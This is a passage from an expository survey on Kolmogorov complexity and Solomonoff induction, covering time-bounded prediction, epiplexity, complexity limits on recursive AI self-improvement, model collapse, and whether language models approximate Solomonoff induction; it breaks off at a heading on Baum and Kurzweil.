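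*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the consequences for prediction of meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to calculate an object's complexity. It presents a recent theorem that if a fast algorithm could estimate time-bounded complexity, a time-limited form of Solomonoff induction would be efficient. For any string x, the estimate would have to be at least K(x) and at most K^t(x) plus a small logarithmic term. Given enough data, a fast predictor could then come close to the true probabilities for any source with a short, fast program.

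The obvious approach is to put a time limit on the programs in Solomonoff's mixture and keep those that fit all the data so far. This can take time exponential in the data's computational depth. Computational depth, a relative of Bennett's measure, is roughly how many bits shorter the description of the data gets when the time limit is removed. If the source has a 1,000-bit program, the depth may be about 1,000 bits, and prediction may take around 2^1000 steps.

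The proof avoids this by dividing the data into blocks. Programs receive all the earlier blocks as input and need to reproduce only the beginning of the current one. By a version of the slow growth law, a fast source with a 1,000-bit program is unlikely to produce data much deeper than 1,000 bits in total. Over 1,000 blocks, the depth averages about one bit per block plus a logarithmic term, so the calculation is manageable for most blocks.

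This predictor needs far more data than the ideal one. Requiring probabilities within 0.1 of the true ones at 90% of the steps multiplies the amount of data by about 1,000 for the ideal predictor, but by about 10^11 in the theorem. Goldberg and colleagues list reducing the amount of data needed as an open problem.

If one-way functions exist, no algorithm can meet the theorem's condition, and no fast predictor can learn every source with a short, fast program. Machine learning can still succeed on ordinary data, because it does not have to predict pseudorandom generators. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the learning algorithms in use have no such general guarantee and are not known to break standard cryptography. Patterns in language are evidently easier to find than a secret key, but these theorems do not explain why.

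### Information for an observer with limited time

A pseudorandom string contains little information according to K, but it looks like pure noise to an observer with limited computing time. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that depends on how much computation the observer can do. They take the shortest description of the data that uses a model the observer has time to run. The information in the model is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the unpredictable remainder is its time-bounded entropy.

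For a pseudorandom string, the best model a fast observer can find is a fair coin. The string therefore has almost no epiplexity and a time-bounded entropy close to its length. A string of zeros has little of either. English text has both, because its many rules take a long model to describe and it is still partly unpredictable.

Epiplexity could help explain why learners benefit from computer-generated data. The output of a fixed program can have at most a constant more Kolmogorov complexity than its input, so a simulator seems to add almost no information. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates financial crises. A model given only the simulated prices can learn a lot from them, because it has to find their structure within its computing budget. If the model is also given the simulator's source code, the remaining epiplexity of the prices may be close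 to zero.

High epiplexity does not mean that the structure is useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues stress that their measure does not guarantee good performance on new kinds of data. A learner might extract a great deal of structure from a million chess games and be no better at predicting the weather.

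## Whether a closed system can improve itself

An AI system that could design a better AI system might start a chain of improvements, with each version designing the next. Some people argue that Kolmogorov complexity rules this out for a closed system, meaning a deterministic computation that receives no input after it starts.

The strongest form of the argument combines two theorems. A program cannot print anything much more complex than itself, and by Legg's lower bound, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must be at least about n bits long. Suppose an AI of one million bits designs a successor without any new information. The successor's complexity is at most a million bits plus a constant, so it cannot learn every sequence of complexity up to two million bits. The AI would need about a million more bits from outside to build a system that could.

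Both theorems are true, though the limit on what a program can produce needs a small correction. The dispute is over what they imply about intelligence.

### How much complexity a closed system can gain

Yudkowsky writes in *Complexity and Intelligence* that no closed system can ever increase in Kolmogorov complexity. Up to a constant, this is right for what a program has printed when it stops. It is slightly wrong for a program that is still running, because a description of its state must also specify how long it has run:

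K(state after t steps) ≤ K(program) + K(t) + a constant

K(t) can be about log₂ t bits, or a little more in a self-delimiting code. For example, a program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is very short, but when its counter reaches a typical 40-bit number, its memory has a complexity of about 40 bits. The complexity can fall again, since a number like 2^40 has a short description.

This gain is tiny. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second for ten billion years would take about 3 × 10^35 steps. The number of any one of those steps can be written in 118 bits, or about 15 characters of plain text.

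Matt Mahoney found a similar limit for a series of programs. In a mailing-list post, *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), he asked for a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent without outside information on how to do it. He excluded genetic algorithms because they select winners by an external test that the agents did not choose. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) describes Mahoney's proposed definition of a self-improving program. A goal gives every output a numerical score, and the program writes a successor that scores better, which does the same, and so on without end.

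Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth version of a closed self-improving program grows no faster than log n. Anyone who has the first version and the number n can produce the nth version by running each program to get the next. The billionth version can therefore be only about 30 bits more complex than the first, apart from small terms. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

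But the theorem does not limit the score. Suppose the goal is to print a large number, and the nth version prints the value of a tower of n twos. The fifth version prints a number with nearly 20,000 digits, and the scores grow far faster than log n. Mahoney's bound would limit intelligence only if greater intelligence always required greater complexity.

### Whether added bits add ability

The halting problem gives one reason to think that ability requires complexity. A solver that correctly decides whether any program of up to n bits halts must be at least about n bits long, by the same diagonal argument that gives Legg's lower bound.

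The theorem gives a minimum size for a halting solver that works, but a larger program need not work any better. Yudkowsky calls it a non sequitur to conclude that an AI could solve more halting problems by taking in more bits. Storing the results of a million coin tosses, for example, would make a solver about a million bits more complex but would not let it decide any more cases.

A defender could reply that the world supplies better information than coin tosses. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with unlimited memory and time could learn the same mathematics in isolation. If it saw a brilliant proof written in the sky, it could have found that proof itself by writing out every possible message of that length, along with its own reaction to each. It could also have simulated a universe full of mathematicians and read their books. Neither method would add more than a few bits to the AI's complexity.

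Some messages would contain mathematics that the AI could not have worked out. For example, a light in the sky might flash the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that halt. The AI could run them all until that many had halted, and conclude that the rest never would. But if the number were too low by one, nothing would look wrong until another program halted, and no program can calculate in general how long that might take. The AI could use the number only if its designers had built it to trust the light.

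This is also a problem for the argument from Legg's theorem. In Legg's construction, the million bits that the AI lacks are a count of the programs that print endless sequences, a number that no program can calculate and no observer could recognise. Connecting the AI to a camera would not give it that number, so the theorem does not explain why an open system could improve when a closed one could not.

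Yudkowsky's reply assumes unlimited memory and time. A real AI could not write out every possible message of even a hundred characters, so a mathematics textbook could save it an enormous search. Achille and Soatto's theorem measures this kind of help, which makes solutions faster to find even if a closed system could eventually have found them.

### Can 500 states decide halting for 50?

To illustrate the gap between a machine's size and its ability, Yudkowsky wrote that he would "drop dead of shock" if a 500-state Turing machine could solve the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states.

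Such a machine very probably exists. There are 201^100 possible rule tables with 50 states, so the number of them that halt takes at most 766 bits to write down. A solver that stored this number could use it the way the AI that trusted the light did. A 500-state table can hold nearly 11,000 bits, which seems to leave plenty of room for the number and the code that uses it.

Yudkowsky's essay links to a comment in which a reader reaches the same conclusion by another method. In this method, the solver first produces a number at least as large as the Busy Beaver value S(50), then simulates the machine for that many steps.

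The reader first claimed that a solver for n-state machines needs only a fixed number of extra states, fewer than 100, so 500 states would be enough for all machines with up to 400 states. The reader withdrew this claim because a Turing machine cannot read its own rule table as an ordinary program can read its own code. But mathematicians already knew that some machine with 3n + 6 states halts after printing at least S(n) ones. For n = 50, that machine has 156 states, which leaves 344 for the simulation and keeping the two tasks apart on the tape. The reader concluded that 500 states are enough even for all 100-state machines. *Improved Bounds for Functions Related to Busy Beavers* (Ben-Amram and Petersen, 2002) had already reduced 3n + 6 to n plus a term that grows more slowly than n.

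The original claim is correct when program length is measured in bits. A solver can contain the slowest halting program of up to n bits, run it to count its steps, and then run any other program for the same number of steps. The solver's length is n bits plus a constant, which nearly matches the lower bound.

The right extra bits can add a lot of ability, so Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about which machines exist. But nobody knows how to find or recognise those bits, since mathematicians have not even settled which six-state machines halt. Yudkowsky also wrote that the vast majority of 500-state machines that seem to solve the halting problem would not solve it for machines with anywhere near 500 states, and the comment gives no reason to doubt that.

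### Better predictors that are no more complex

The Twitter user @atroyn applied the argument to prediction in a thread that *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and answers. @atroyn defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world, and argues that a more intelligent program must capture more of the world's complexity and so must be more complex itself. An AI could then improve itself only by writing a program more complex than itself, which @atroyn considers a contradiction.

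According to the reply, a program that predicts better need not be more complex. A program that approximates Solomonoff induction can be short, while a bad predictor can be very complex because of the particular mistakes it makes. One commenter gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. A crude program stores the coordinates of a hundred points on the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. A better program stores the starting position, the velocity and the strength of gravity, and calculates a parabola. If each number takes 20 bits, the crude program stores 4,000 bits of data and the better one stores 100.

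Another commenter suggests that @atroyn meant to compare only the shortest programs at each level of ability. If no shorter program predicts as well as a given one, then any program that predicts better must be at least as long. This is true, but it doesn't rule out a better successor that is the same length or longer by a constant. It also applies to hardly any real program. Suppose programmers write an AI with a complexity of 8 million bits when one million would be enough to predict equally well. That AI could write a better successor with a complexity of up to about 8 million bits without violating either theorem.

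Commenters also objected that the argument would rule out evolution and the growth of a child's mind. These are imperfect counterexamples, because species and children receive information from their surroundings. The universe as a whole is a better counterexample, if its laws are deterministic and nothing reaches it from outside. In Yudkowsky's example of a short program that simulates a universe, civilisations arise and learn mathematics inside a closed system. He traces their knowledge to their evolved minds, and those minds to natural selection, which keeps whatever works. He accepts that a mind without sensory input has limits, but he thinks they lie at the level of such a civilisation.

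### Whether a program already has its successor's abilities

Yampolskiy offers a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it rewrites its own code and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof works only because its definition counts everything a program's later versions do as done by the original program. Under that definition, no program could improve by any method. Yudkowsky had already compared this kind of reasoning to claiming that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

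AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself, is a practical counterexample. One reply to @atroyn compared AlphaZero after a single game of practice with AlphaZero after 10^20 games. Their source code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games, so their complexity is almost the same, but only the second can play well without a long wait. The rules of Go are part of the program, and a pseudorandom generator can supply any random numbers, so this kind of learning needs no outside input.

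A system can also improve by doing the same work faster, which need not change its complexity. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) uses Moore's law to estimate that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times faster than a person on hardware of the same cost. It could read an average book in one second and complete a college course in ten minutes. Hall distinguishes this speedup from the ability to learn without limit, but he finds it hard not to consider such a system more powerful than a human.

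Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the change beneficial. It could make itself faster without new information. However, by Löb's theorem, a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary mathematics cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A program therefore cannot use its own axioms to prove that a successor with the same axioms will prove only true statements. This makes it difficult to justify a rewrite by proof alone, whatever the length of the program.

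In the 1940s, John von Neumann considered the related puzzle that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complicated forms. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his suggestion that above some critical size, automata can produce others that are "more complex and of higher potentialities" than themselves. Measured by K, a closed system could do this only to the small extent that running time allows. But von Neumann was describing "the potentiality to do things", which can grow while the shortest description stays almost the same length.

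### Facts that a system has to observe

The closed-system argument is right about facts that don't follow from what an AI already knows. If someone tosses a coin and hides the result, the AI cannot work out how it landed, and neither can any successor it designs. The same is true of the shape of a coastline or the contents of a letter, unless something the AI already knows determines them.

The data-processing inequality makes this precise. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply it to a learner that tries to identify an unknown mechanism M from observations D and background information B. If Y is the learner's output, then

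I(M : Y) ≤ I(M : D, B)

where I(M : Y) is the average number of bits that Y provides about M. Processing the data can preserve or lose information about M but cannot create any. Levin proved similar results for algorithmic information, which also allow for certain computations that use random numbers.

These limits apply to all the information in the data, and a learner with limited time may have extracted only a small part of it. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list of n zeros and ones that contains a single 1 at an unknown position. If the learner has time to check only b places, it gains on average

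log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b) bits

With 1,024 places, the whole list contains 10 bits of information about the position of the 1. A learner that checks half of the places has an even chance of finding the 1 and gaining all 10 bits. Otherwise it rules out half the positions and gains one bit, so it gains 5.5 bits on average. With twice as much time, it would always gain all 10 bits from the same list.

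An isolated AI could make progress in this way for a very long time. It could prove new theorems from axioms it already had, or find patterns in old measurements it had never analysed. The inequality would stop it from learning the result of an experiment that its existing information left open.

### Training on one's own output

A language model can write text for its successor to learn from, which might seem to be a simple route to self-improvement. Zenil and colleagues show that this gives no reason to expect improvement if the successor only learns to imitate the text. Suppose the old model produces text with probabilities Q and the new one predicts it with probabilities R. The new model's average log loss is

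H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's text is, which the new model cannot change. D(Q‖R) is the extra loss from any difference between the two models, and it is zero only if R equals Q. If the old model names Paris as the capital of Australia 70% of the time and Canberra 30% of the time, a new model that minimizes the loss will do the same.

A student trained on a limited sample also picks up random errors. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each generation copies the answer frequencies in N samples from the previous generation. They measure diversity as the chance that two random draws give different answers. On average, this chance falls by 1/N of its value each generation, so with 100 samples it halves in about 69 generations. Eventually only one answer remains, and it may be wrong. Real training is more complicated, but researchers have observed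 a similar loss of diversity, known as model collapse, in models trained repeatedly on generated data.

Data from outside can correct the drift even if its share shrinks towards zero over the generations, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. Zenil and colleagues therefore reject as too strong the claim that the share must stay above some fixed level in every generation. In their model, each generation's probabilities are a weighted average of the true probabilities and the previous generation's, and the weight on the true probabilities is the share of outside data. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

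They also retract the claim that a preference for short programs lets a learner escape the data-processing inequality or Levin's results. Such a preference may help the learner find a pattern with less computation, but it provides no information about the particular world the learner is in.

Their result about imitation does not apply if something selects which outputs the successor learns from. For example, a model might write a thousand attempted proofs, and its successor might train only on the fifty that a proof checker accepts. The successor would then imitate a better mathematician than the original model. Zenil and colleagues accept that such systems can improve, as can programs that learn chess by playing against themselves, because the rules determine who wins regardless of how the program evaluates its position.

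They call a loop closed only when the model supplies its own targets and judgements, so they do not count these systems as closed. Under the program-size definition, a chess program that contains the rules and receives no input is closed. The results do not conflict. A computation without input can improve at any task for which it contains a reliable test, if it has enough time.

The difficult case is an AI that has to improve its own tests. Zenil and colleagues warn that it might mistake agreement with itself for correctness. Yampolskiy points out that nobody knows how to test for intelligence above one's own level, and that a new version might be better at chess but worse at poker. These are serious obstacles to unlimited self-improvement, and a longer program would not remove them.

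### Systems that learn from outside

Arguments about systems without input do not apply to the AI systems that now help with AI research, because these systems are not closed in either sense. They receive new data, run experiments, get test results and use hardware that other people build. Zhang and colleagues report that even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code that controls a language model, relies on external benchmarks and on criteria that people designed.

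Zhang and colleagues review experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which language models criticised and revised their own answers. The gains levelled off after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revised reasoning was often worse. Those models are now old, but the results fit the view that improvement requires a reliable test.

Hall writes that critics came to call unlimited machine self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy" after earlier programs, such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, showed early promise and then stopped making progress. He considers this good evidence about those programs but weak evidence about all possible programs. His main counterexample is the scientific community, which for centuries has kept extending what it can learn, with the help of constant observation and experiment.

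## Whether neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction

A neural network computes its output from its input and a large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts to reduce the network's loss on examples. Language models are neural networks that predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their main training minimises log loss, the measure used in Solomonoff induction's regret bound, and some researchers have concluded that language models approximate Solomonoff induction.

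### From log loss to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose a network trains on many coin-toss records. Half come from a fair coin and half from a coin with two heads, and the records aren't labeled by coin. Among the records that begin with three heads, 17 out of 18 continue with a fourth. Predicting the actual frequencies minimizes average log loss, so a perfectly trained network gives heads a probability of 17/18 after three heads.

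Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After three heads, a forecaster who started with equal weights on the two coins puts a weight of 8/9 on the two-headed coin and 1/9 on the fair one. The probability of another head is then 8/9 plus half of 1/9, or 17/18. The network reaches this number without being given Bayes' rule or a description of the two coins.

In the general case described by Li and Teng, each training sequence comes from a source ν drawn with probability w(ν). The predictor with the lowest average log loss is the mixture ξ that gives each source the starting weight w(ν). The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new sequence only by computing its prediction from the earlier symbols, which researchers call in-context learning.

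A network's prior over possible sources comes from its training data. If the sources are programs, and a program of L bits turns up with probability 2^-L, a perfect network is a Solomonoff predictor. If the data are human writing, the prior reflects what people write. Zenil and colleagues point out that minimising log loss fits the network to whatever data it gets and does not favour short programs.

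### Training on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the output of random programs run on a universal machine. Choosing the programs by coin tosses weights the data according to the universal prior, without anyone having to calculate those weights.

Many random programs never stop, so the experimenters had to limit program length and running time. The target is therefore a computable mixture over short, fast programs, and by Putnam's argument there are computable sequences that it never learns to predict. Raising the limits brings the target closer to Solomonoff induction, but the networks also get closer only if they can still be trained to approximate the target.

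The experiments used several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind current language models. Grau-Moya and colleagues report that larger networks predicted better and that some of what the networks learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. It is hard to say how close the networks came to Solomonoff induction, because nobody can compute its predictions.

In a 2026 follow-up, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues present the same method as a form of compression. They say a network that minimises log loss learns to approximate Bayesian prediction over the processes that could have produced the data. According to Li and Teng, the follow-up does not settle what happens when training is imperfect, as it always is in practice.

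### A small average error can hide a large one

Li and Teng (October 2026) study a network whose average log loss over a whole sequence is η bits above the lowest possible value. They ask how much this gap can add to the total squared error in Solomonoff's convergence theorem.

The extra error, averaged over sources according to their training weights, is at most 0.69 · η. For a gap η of 0.001 bits, the total extra error is less than 0.001 over a sequence of any length.

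The guarantee for a single source is much weaker. For a source of complexity K, the error can be of the order of

K + η · 2^K

The first term is the usual bound for the ideal predictor, and the second comes from imperfect training. The table gives both for η = 0.001, leaving out constant factors.

| Complexity of the source | Ideal term | Term from imperfect training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10 | 1 |
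| 20 bits | 20 | about 1,000 |
| 30 bits | 30 | about 1 million |
| 40 bits | 40 | about 1 billion |

Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable for infinitely many sources. Their proof builds a predictor that copies the ideal mixture except after one rare opening, where it treats the next symbols as coin tosses. If the mixture gives that opening a probability of 2^-30, only about one training sequence in a billion begins that way, so a million bad predictions after it add only about 0.001 bits to the average loss. But on a source that always produces this opening, the predictor makes all of the bad predictions. AI tools drafted the paper's proofs. Li and Teng say they checked and revised all of them, and this one is short enough to check by hand.

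The theorem shows that such a predictor can exist, but not whether ordinary training ever produces one. It does mean a low average loss guarantees almost nothing about an individual source. Thirty bits is less than four characters of plain text, and for a 300-bit source the second term is about 10^87.

The results are better for groups of related sources, because they depend on the group's total share of the training data. Suppose the gap is one bit and the group makes up 1% of the data. The network's extra error compared with the ideal mixture for that group alone is then at most about 110 on average. If the group's share rises to 10%, the bound falls to about 17. Li and Teng use this to explain why adding data on important but rare tasks helps, and why developers who retrain a model for a new task often mix in some of the original data.

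By the same reasoning, the choice of universal machine matters more for a trained network than for an exact Solomonoff predictor. For exact predictors, changing the machine adds at most a constant c to the regret bound. If a network is trained on programs for one machine and tested using another machine's prior weights, the term from imperfect training can grow by a factor of about 4^c. When c is 10 bits, that factor is about a million, and interpreters between real programming languages are far longer than 10 bits.

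### Claims about language models

In *Transformers as Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), Young and Witbrock hypothesized that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing method of sequence prediction, and they discussed evidence for and against this.

In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) now considers this line of research incomplete. Solomonoff induction predicts one sequence from its own beginning, whereas a language model first learns from a collection of separate texts. Joining the texts into one long sequence would give the predictor extra information through their order. If they were sorted alphabetically, for example, the predictor would learn to expect the next text to come later in the alphabet.

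Young's alternative starts with a weighted mixture of all universal machines, each with its own Solomonoff prior. After each text in the collection, the mixture shifts weight toward the machines that made that text more probable, then predicts the next one. The complexity of the process that generated the texts limits the total extra error, so the average extra error per text approaches zero as the collection grows.

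Young also proves that, for a single sequence, these two-level mixtures are exactly the Solomonoff predictors, described differently. The two-level version models training better, but it is no easier to compute, and the proof does not show that any actual language model approximates it.

Wan and Mei's *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the stronger claim that reducing a language model's loss approximates the Solomonoff prior, and that predicting the next token is an approximate form of Solomonoff induction.

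They turn the model into a set of programs. A code based on the model's probabilities can store a text x in about −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability the model gives the whole text. A program that combines this code with the model and a decoder prints x, so it contributes to the Solomonoff mixture M(x). The total weight of all such programs is therefore at most M(x). A better model encodes x in fewer bits, which raises this lower bound on M(x).

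Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but object that a rising lower bound need not come close to M(x). For example, a model that has not learned to calculate the first million binary digits of pi needs about a million bits to store them, so its programs have a total weight of 2^-1,000,000 or less. If a 1,000-bit program calculates the digits, M(x) is at least 2^-1,000. Improving the model's predictions of ordinary text would not narrow this gap.

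In a later version of the paper, Wan and Mei explicitly assume that their quantity is close to M(x). If this is true, the model's predictions resemble Solomonoff's. But the dispute is about whether a language model's programs account for most of the weight, so the assumption needs separate evidence.

### Twenty-six models and three digits

Zenil and colleagues looked for such evidence by having 26 versions of language models from five families predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The models had between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, and none of the largest commercial systems was included.

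Nobody can compute the full Solomonoff mixture, so the comparison used a small class of programs whose mixture is easy to calculate. A program's length depends mainly on how many digits it specifies, at about 1.6 bits each.

| Type of program | Number | Length of each |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat one digit | 3 | 3.6 bits |
| Repeat a block of two to five digits | 360 | 6.2 to 12.3 bits |
| Calculate each digit from the previous one | 81 | 9.3 bits |
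| Calculate each digit from the previous two | 177,147 | 20.4 bits |
| Total | 177,591 | |

With weights of 2^-L, each program in the first row has about 117,000 times the weight of one in the fourth.

The test compares a language model with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts the next digit only from how often each digit has appeared. The code extends the "add ½" rule of prequential coding to three digits. By dominance, a mixture that gives the KT code a starting weight of 10% uses at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32, more bits than the KT code on any sequence. Zenil and colleagues built such a mixture from their class of programs and found that the largest excess was 3.316 bits.

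All 26 models exceeded this allowance on at least one sequence of 24 digits. On each model's worst sequence, the best model used 4.5 bits more than the KT code, the median model 36.5 more and the worst model 128 more. Over 24 digits, this means that the median model typically gave the correct digit about a third of the probability that the KT code gave it, and the worst model about one fortieth.

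The models did poorly against a method that only counts digits, but these results do not refute the claim that they approximate Solomonoff induction. The allowance of 3.32 bits comes from giving the KT code a weight of 10%. In the full Solomonoff mixture, the code's weight depends on the length of its program. If that program takes 200 bits on the chosen machine, the regret bound allows even the ideal predictor to trail the KT code by up to 200 bits, more than any of the 26 models did. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have a guarantee with a larger constant.

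Under dominance, the shortfall must eventually stop growing, so a better test is to check whether it does. Zenil and colleagues extended the sequences to 256 digits for six of the models. The shortfalls of the three that had done best levelled off at roughly 7, 8 and 13 bits. Those of the other three kept growing, but more and more slowly. This is some evidence against dominance for those three, but 256 digits may be too few to show a shortfall levelling off at several hundred bits.

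Zenil and colleagues also trained a small network on output from the class of programs. It trailed the KT code by 112 bits and was still losing about 5 bits per digit. The comparison is unfair to the network because the mixture it was compared with included the KT code, while the network's training data did not. A perfect mixture over the 177,591 programs alone would have infinite loss on any sequence that none of them prints, so learning the training data better could have made the network's result worse.

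They also tested whether a model's predictions could come from any mixture over the class, whatever the weights. In 80 of 91 measurements the predictions could not, and in the other 11 the models' outputs varied too much between repeated readings to tell. But every program in the class follows a fixed rule, so any predictor that allows for other possibilities fails this test. The full Solomonoff mixture would fail too, because it includes random sources and many longer programs.

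The format of the test also affected the results. A language model can assign probability to any token, so Zenil and colleagues kept only the probabilities of the three digits and rescaled them to add up to 1. For one model, this discarded up to 83% of the probability. The three models that levelled off also put the most probability on tokens other than these digits, which makes their good results harder to interpret.

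Measurements of the effect of model size have the same weakness. Zenil and colleagues scored each model on a scale where 0 means its losses depend on program length as the mixture's do, and 1 means they depend on it as little as the KT code's do. In one family of models, the score fell from 1.42 to 0.08 as the models got larger, but in another it rose from 0.70 to 1.63. Adding a space after each digit removed most of the first trend and moved one model in the second family from 2.47 to −1.74. They conclude that the measurements don't establish an effect of size in either direction.

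The tests therefore support the limited conclusion that training on log loss does not by itself provide the guarantee of this particular mixture. Nobody has shown that these models have the full Solomonoff guarantee. The tests provide little evidence about how well the models predict language, which they were trained to do.

### Language models as compressors

Because log loss is also a code length, any predictor can serve as a compressor. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang et al., 2024) used this to measure the generality of language models. The largest model tested, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained mainly on text. But it compressed small pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

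These figures leave out the size of the model, which the recipient needs to decompress the data. At two bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so for one gigabyte of data, the compressed file and the model together are about 140 times as large as the original. Delétang and colleagues also report results that include model size, and in these their large models lose their advantage. Much smaller transformers still compress text when their size is included, but do badly on images and sound.

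The size of the model matters less for larger collections of data. On photographs, Chinchilla saves about 15 percentage points more than PNG, so its total output, including the model, would be smaller than PNG's after about 930 gigabytes. Prequential coding avoids sending the parameters but requires encoding the training data too, so it does not help someone who wants to send only one gigabyte of photographs.

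Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Is Compression*, report that large models compress images, audio and video about twice as well as standard lossless formats, again without counting the size of the models. They take better compression as a sign of better understanding. Zenil and colleagues reply that the gains alone do not justify this conclusion. They also reject the claim that such results exceed Claude Shannon's proven limit on compression. That limit depends on the true probabilities of the data, so beating particular compressors does not mean exceeding it.

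A neural network must compress data well to approximate Solomonoff induction, but good compression is only weak evidence that it does. Any good general predictor will compress data with visible regularities, such as common words or areas of uniform colour, and it can find these regularities without considering all programs or giving more weight to shorter ones.

Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment on 48 hidden rules for generating bits. Each method saw the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to continue it for another 64. Context-tree weighting, the method used in the practical version of AIXI, had a log loss of 0.8 bits per symbol, compared with 6.9 for a small transformer trained on the same 16 bits. But both predicted only about 54% of the later bits correctly, hardly better than guessing. A mixture that gave equal weight to each rule in an explicit list of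 candidates got 75% right.

The mixture had a large advantage because the correct rule was always on its list. The experiment gives little support to the universal prior, since weighting the same list by program length instead of equally reduced accuracy to 65%. Equal weights may have done better because the 48 rules came in equal numbers from four families rather than being drawn according to their length.

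### Simplicity bias

Neural networks might succeed because they favour simple patterns, even if they don't use the universal prior. Mingard and colleagues (2025) tested this on small networks that turn several yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If all of them were equally likely, even the simplest function would almost never appear.

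Mingard and colleagues set the parameters of untrained networks at random and recorded which functions the networks computed. Simple functions appeared far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a function f was close to

2^−C(f)

where C(f) is an estimate of complexity based on how well Lempel–Ziv compression, a method that looks for repeated blocks, shortens the function's list of answers. Different ways of choosing the random parameters gave similar results.

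This bias could explain why networks with many parameters do not simply memorise their training data. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions that fit the data. If each extra bit also halves the probability of each function, the complex functions no longer outweigh the simple ones just because there are more of them. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by changing the networks, the networks did worse at learning simple functions.

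Some researchers use Lempel–Ziv compression as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and see a qualitative similarity between neural networks and Solomonoff induction. Both include all hypotheses in principle, and both give exponentially more weight to simpler ones.

Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting and possibly significant, but he rejects the inference from a match with one compressor to a match with the universal prior. Every computable prior corresponds to some code, so a match with Lempel–Ziv shows which patterns these networks favour but doesn't show that they favour simplicity in a universal sense. A function's Lempel–Ziv complexity can be far greater than the length of its shortest program. For example, if a secure pseudorandom generator supplied the function's answers, Lempel–Ziv could barely compress them, even though a short program computes the function.

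Mingard and colleagues can reply that other complexity measures gave similar results, so the bias does not depend on one compressor. This makes it more likely that the networks favour a broad range of simple patterns. But any measure that is quick to calculate would also miss the generator's short program.

Sterkenburg thinks it is more useful to study the networks' inductive bias than to treat Solomonoff induction as a gold standard, and he regards the Lempel–Ziv result as a starting point for that study.

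## What genome size and code length say about building intelligence

Brains have inductive biases too. People inherit some of theirs, and the size of the human genome limits how much they can inherit. Several writers have inferred from this that the design behind human intelligence is compact, and some have gone on to argue that engineers could reproduce it.

### Why the genome cannot list the brain's connections

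The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to specify, so the whole genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. People have two copies, one from each parent, but the copies are so similar that the second adds little information.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses an estimate of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or connections between neurons, in the brain. Storing even one bit for each of 10^14 synapses would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome. A complete list of the synapses would also have to specify which neurons each one connects. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that such a list would take about 260 terabytes for the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

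The genome of the small worm *C. elegans* has more than enough capacity to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of all possible connections has about 91,000 entries. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, enough to store the table about 2,000 times at one bit per entry.

The human genome must contain rules for growing a brain and for changing it through experience. A rule can be much shorter than a list of the connections it produces. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, specifies a grid of any size. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) also concludes that brain development follows orderly rules rather than working like a look-up table.

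Although 775 megabytes is small compared with the synapses, as plain text it would fill about 600 books of 200,000 words each. The mouse genome is about the same size, so genome size does not explain why people are more intelligent than mice.

### Baum and Kurzweil

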